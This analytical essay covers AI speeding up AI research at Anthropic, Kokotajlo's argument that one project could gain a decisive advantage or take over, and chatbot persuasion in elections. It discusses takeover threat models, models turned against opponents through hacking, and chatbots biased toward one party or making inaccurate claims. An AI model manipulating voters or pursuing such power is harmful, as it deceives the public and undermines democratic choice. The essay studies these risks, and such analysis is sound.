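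When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reservations about a similar, earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

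Results on tests of research skill are mixed. AI models already do very well when given a fixed goal. In one test, Claude has to speed up the training code for a small model as much as possible. It averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

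The evidence is weaker on judgement, which Anthropic describes as the remaining human advantage. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown the outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Because the test includes only moments when the researcher chose poorly, it shows that the models improved but not that they generally choose better than people.

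In a later measure of its work as a whole, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

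"Led" means that the model does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. Independent ratings would be more convincing, but the rise in the AI-led share from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be only a quirk of the ratings. The rise may still exaggerate the change in output, because a task can move from "collaboration" to "led" without getting done much faster.

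### METR's assessment

These figures describe how people at Anthropic work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how fast the company's models were improving. It concludes that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public estimate of Anthropic's progress is based on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

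Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Benchmark scores are also approaching the maximum, and METR is unsure how well they predict performance on real work.

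METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

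Readers cannot check most of this. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information and cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

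Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. A model's capabilities depend on both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If training power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
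2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the pace.

Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times. This supports the estimate somewhat, but METR's criticism of surveys also applies to the staff reports.

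The second step assumes that computing power for experiments did not speed up along with labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did, since a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but that does not rule out faster growth in computing power for research.

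Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, so Anthropic would need only three times as much labour rather than nine. A threefold increase is closer to the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. In this model, labour accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration and computing power for 45 percent, which reduces AI's share from 80 to 44 percent.

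This calculation assumes that extra computing power costs the same however much Anthropic buys. If the price rises steeply as the company buys more, it will have bought less, and AI's share is larger. According to Tadepalli, the cost of extra power would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80 percent. METR may also have credited AI with the effects of the extra computing power because nobody would have wanted it without AI.

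Tadepalli quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up AI research, but mainly by making it worthwhile to use more chips. That is weaker support for an explosion on a fixed number of computers. METR's result does not measure r either. At r = 0.8, handing work over to AI would also speed up progress at first, and progress would slow only after no new tasks were left to hand over.

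### The threshold that Anthropic set

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a speedup above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the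 company's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The measured speed-up probably rose gradually, even though the assessment jumped from "not yet" to "met". The uncertainty around METR's estimate is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The policy's threshold of 2 is a convention for deciding when to take precautions. Nothing in the research process changes at that point, whereas at r = 1 progress changes from slowing down to speeding up. A company can see from its benchmark scores that it is approaching a speed-up of 2, but those scores give it very little warning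 that it is approaching r = 1.

### Faster and slower forecasts

METR's result surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Outsiders also had less information. Including unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, as one could from released models alone.

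Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the contributing forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

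Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's automation figures to project that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection is weakly supported because it rests on two measurements six months apart, one of them close to zero, and because the last tasks that people hand over are likely to be the hardest.

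Ege Erdil, whose study of research returns Whitfill and Wu cite, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The two sides can agree on everything METR measured and still disagree about the future. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, or if the remaining human tasks are hard to automate, AI may not be able to do much more than double the pace of progress without more chips. If Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating over the next year while its computing power for research grows at the old rate, the case for slower progress will be hard to defend.

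### Whether a lead can become decisive

An intelligence explosion would be abrupt even if only one company existed. Whether it would also decide a contest between companies or countries depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that with AI improving AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could gain the ability to take over the world even without a sudden explosion in AI progress. He was answering the view that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and that no project could pull away because others would be close behind. He put the chance of a single project gaining this ability at 30 percent or more, even if progress was as smooth as his opponents expected.

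The argument starts from Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn the gap between two players into a chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the gap in points, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 90 percent of the time. This is Hirshleifer's difference formula with k at about 0.0058. Kokotajlo applies the idea to war and thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had a 400-point lead over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also imagines the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910.

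If a 30-year lead was decisive then, the equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times. The ratings for countries are his guesses, since nobody can replay such wars. They also compare armies that never fought each other, and real opponents are rarely 30 years apart.

To explain how a project could get that far ahead, Kokotajlo imagines projects that each make discoveries and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the leader is the project with the most secrets. It does not need to discover more than the rest of the world combined. If it also makes secret discoveries faster than any other project, its lead keeps growing.

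The lead grows in number of discoveries, but its length in time depends on how much research is public. Suppose two projects start level, and the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year while its rival makes 10. After five years the leader is 10 discoveries ahead. If neither has any other source of discoveries, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's present position. If both can also use 50 published discoveries a year, the rival needs only two months, which is too short even by Kokotajlo's most generous conversion.

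Leaks shorten the lead further. Kokotajlo expects them to continue at roughly their present rate even if research becomes many times faster, because companies will still consist of people working in ordinary offices. A project could then make progress between leaks that would take years at today's pace. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, which he attributes to a whole economy being leakier than a single project.

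He also doubts that rivals could easily unite against the leader, since AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to each other, and sharing that progress would be harder than organising a trade embargo. He does not think a company would have to sell its best technology to survive, because investors had long been willing to fund loss-making AI companies.

Soon after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo added a note conceding, after criticism from others, especially Christiano, that it needed a significantly improved version. The essay's closing scenario shows one of the difficulties. A leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, but he starts from 10 to 100 times. At that speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and most of that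 range falls short of the 30 years he considers decisive or only just reaches it.

The feedback loop changes the value of a lead, an effect that Kokotajlo acknowledges his simple model leaves out. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but six months later, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. When the leader has completed ten doublings, its software is about six times as efficient as its rival's if r is 1.2, twice as efficient if r is 1, and only 15 percent more efficient if r is 0.8. The advantage from a six-month lead therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured well.

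A rival can also make up for worse software with more computers. Twice as many chips would cancel a twofold software lead, and if experiments are a bottleneck, the extra chips would also help the rival's research. A company with a large software lead but an ordinary supply of chips is therefore in a weaker position than the essay's account of secret discoveries suggests.

Companies keep some of their advances to themselves. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it could help competitors, and it releases its strongest models to the public late or not at all. But so far rivals have stayed close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones soon after Mythos Preview did, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only six to seven months. A rumour that somebody had solved two famous mathematical problems was enough for OpenAI to start a large effort of its own.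 Just knowing that something is possible helps rivals, and no company can use a discovery publicly while keeping its existence secret.

One AI developer's progress does not undo another's, and several can sell good models at the same time, so a small lead in quality does not automatically win the whole market. For a small lead to be suddenly decisive, the leader would have to use its models against opponents, such as by breaking into networks or fighting a war. It might then be ahead in many such contests at once, because a better general model would improve its abilities in all of them. It could also prepare without warning, since it would be running its newest models internally while outsiders saw only older ones.

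## Elections

Winning votes, like hacking, is a way to turn a lead in AI into power over opponents. American and British elections are usually winner-take-all by law, and campaigns compete until a fixed date, so a small shift in votes can decide a close race. Countries that allocate parliamentary seats in proportion to votes are less exposed, because a small shift usually moves only a seat or two. AI could produce such a shift by talking with many voters at once and arguing for one candidate.

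### How small a shift changes the winner

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million, with 2,912,790 to Al Gore's 2,912,253. If 269 Bush voters had switched to Gore, Gore would have won the state's 25 electoral votes (the votes that states cast to choose the president) and become president.

Few elections are that close. The table shows the deciding state in each presidential election since 2000, which is the state that gives the winner an electoral majority when the states are ranked by the winner's margin.

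| Year | Deciding state | Margin (percentage points) | Voters who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida | 0.009 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 2004 | Ohio | 2.1 | 1 in 95 |
| 2008 | Colorado | 9.0 | 1 in 22 |
| 2012 | Colorado | 5.4 | 1 in 37 |
| 2016 | Wisconsin | 0.8 | 1 in 260 |
| 2020 | Wisconsin | 0.6 | 1 in 320 |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania | 1.7 | 1 in 120 |

Most seats in Congress are much safer than this, but a few close races can still decide control of a chamber. In 2024 Republicans won the House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215, and their three narrowest wins had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes. Fewer than 4,000 switched votes in those three districts would have given Democrats the majority. Nobody knew beforehand which districts would be closest, and polls often miss by several points, so a campaign has to spread its effort over many races to reach the few that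 decide control.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Two large studies of persuasion by chatbots appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinion 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

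Two of the models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 |
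| A later version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the best of several draft replies, added to open models | 2.3 |
| The same addition to commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Training and instructions thus mattered more than model size. Based on the trend in the data, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from size alone.

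The fourth row of the table is a clear case of integration, because the underlying model does not change. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each draft reply would shift the other person's view, and the system sent the draft with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts are similar to each other, which gives the second model fewer distinct options to rank.

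Persuasive models mostly changed people's minds by making many factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making more claims.

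The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. About two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

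Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to switch candidates after a shift of a few points. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though substantially larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

Newer models have since beaten skilled people at the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the models only tied with debaters who had practised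 against them. The advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read long replies, which is more likely in a paid survey than on a doorstep or in a text message.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that talks to voters in spring will have lost most of the effect by November.

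### Getting voters to talk

A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both steps. In their survey experiments with about 10,400 people, a chatbot was roughly as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. They then ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

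The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. They assumed that five in every hundred conversations would win a vote, based on how much support for a policy had changed about a month after the experiment. They estimated that each vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising.

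That comparison favours the chatbots because it assumes that video advertisements keep only 1 percent of their measured effect outside a survey, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted gave a median estimate of about 14 percent for advertisements, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 a vote. The researchers chose the lowest estimate because real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. They acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots can do.

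Even with these generous assumptions, a chatbot could have changed few results. In Florida in 2000, switching the 269 votes needed to change the result would have taken about 5,400 conversations and cost about $20,000. About 600,000 people, equal to a tenth of those who voted, would have had to see the advertisement. In Wisconsin in 2020, Trump needed about 10,300 Biden voters to switch. If all 3.3 million people who voted there had seen the advertisement, about 29,000 would have talked with the chatbot and fewer than 1,500 would have switched.

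Campaigns also need their own supporters to vote, and AI may be better suited to that. In the second of two British experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Signing increased mainly among people who already agreed, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so studies of opinions may be a poor guide to what AI can do for turnout. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition. Ordinary campaign texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle is getting people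 to engage at all.

### Campaigns in 2026

The same bottleneck appeared in an actual campaign, the April 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot made by Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received a message and over 10,000 replied, which is again about 0.9 percent.

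If 5% of those conversations won Taylor a vote, the chatbot added about 500 votes. That was too few to affect the result, because Taylor won by a large margin. It would also have been too few to change the state's closest recent Supreme Court race, which a conservative won by nearly 6,000 votes in 2019. The published figures cover messages and replies, and nobody has shown how many of the 10,000 voted differently.

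More campaigns have since adopted such systems. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for over 100 in 2026, and it was about halfway to that goal by July, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both companies sell the service, so they have a reason to present it favorably, but even Vector's figures imply only about one conversation per hundred texts.

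Voters can also ask chatbots about elections themselves. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8 percent of US adults said they were doing so in mid-October. Most want facts, such as the date of the election, and few ask whom to vote for, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). That article summarises research that specialists presented at a meeting just before the November 2026 midterms. One of the specialists, Kevin Greene, found that chatbots' answers about voting times, places and eligibility were mostly 92 to 95 percent accurate, but less accurate in Spanish.

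None of the field evidence from 2025 and 2026, including the midterms, shows that AI changed who won an election, but such a change would be hard to detect. A campaign that made one voter in 200 switch would have reversed the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to ask people how they voted, and they would need about 320,000 answers to detect an effect of that size reliably. The Wisconsin figures are therefore more informative than the lack of a proven case. They suggest that too few people talked with the chatbot for it to affect any but the closest races.

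### Whether the two sides cancel out

Kokotajlo suggested that AI might shift power before it changes the economy, and persuasion is one of the clearest ways this could happen. AI can already persuade people, and small open-weight models do it well enough that safeguards on the best commercial models would not prevent its use. The effect also only needs to last until polling day. A campaign that introduces a new persuasion method in the last two weeks leaves its opponents little time to copy it, and the winner keeps the office, for ten years in Taylor's case, long after voters' opinions have drifted back.

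However, opponents can buy the same tools. Under Tullock's contest formula, the odds stay the same if both sides improve by the same proportion. The experiments measured the effect of hearing only one side, whereas voters in a close race hear from both. The side that loses to a new method also has years to learn it before the next election. In the long run, campaigns may spend more on AI without either side gaining an advantage, much like trading firms that all pay for faster cables.

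The effects cancel out only if both campaigns reach the same voters at the same time with equally good tools, and one campaign may adopt them sooner. A model may also argue better for one side than the other. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are told to be truthful.

If both campaigns rent the same system, its supplier gains influence, because the supplier can decide which positions the system will argue for and how well. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their study of debaters. A general chatbot could have a similar influence on people who ask it for advice. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots were already recommending candidates in October 2026. Suppose chatbots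 favoured one party and this led 2 percent of the people who consulted them about an election to switch to it. If 8 percent of voters consulted them, one voter in 625 would switch, enough to reverse only the 2000 election in the table above. If half of voters did, one in 100 would switch, enough to reverse the 2000, 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections.

The chatbots would be no more persuasive in the second case than in the first. About half of American adults already use them, so the change would only require people who now ask about recipes and homework to ask about candidates too. Opponents could not easily cancel out such a bias by running their own chatbots, because voters would have to choose to use them. But they could expose it, because anyone can question a public chatbot, whereas a campaign's texts are private. Journalists and rival parties can ask the chatbot the same questions as voters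 before the election and publish the replies.
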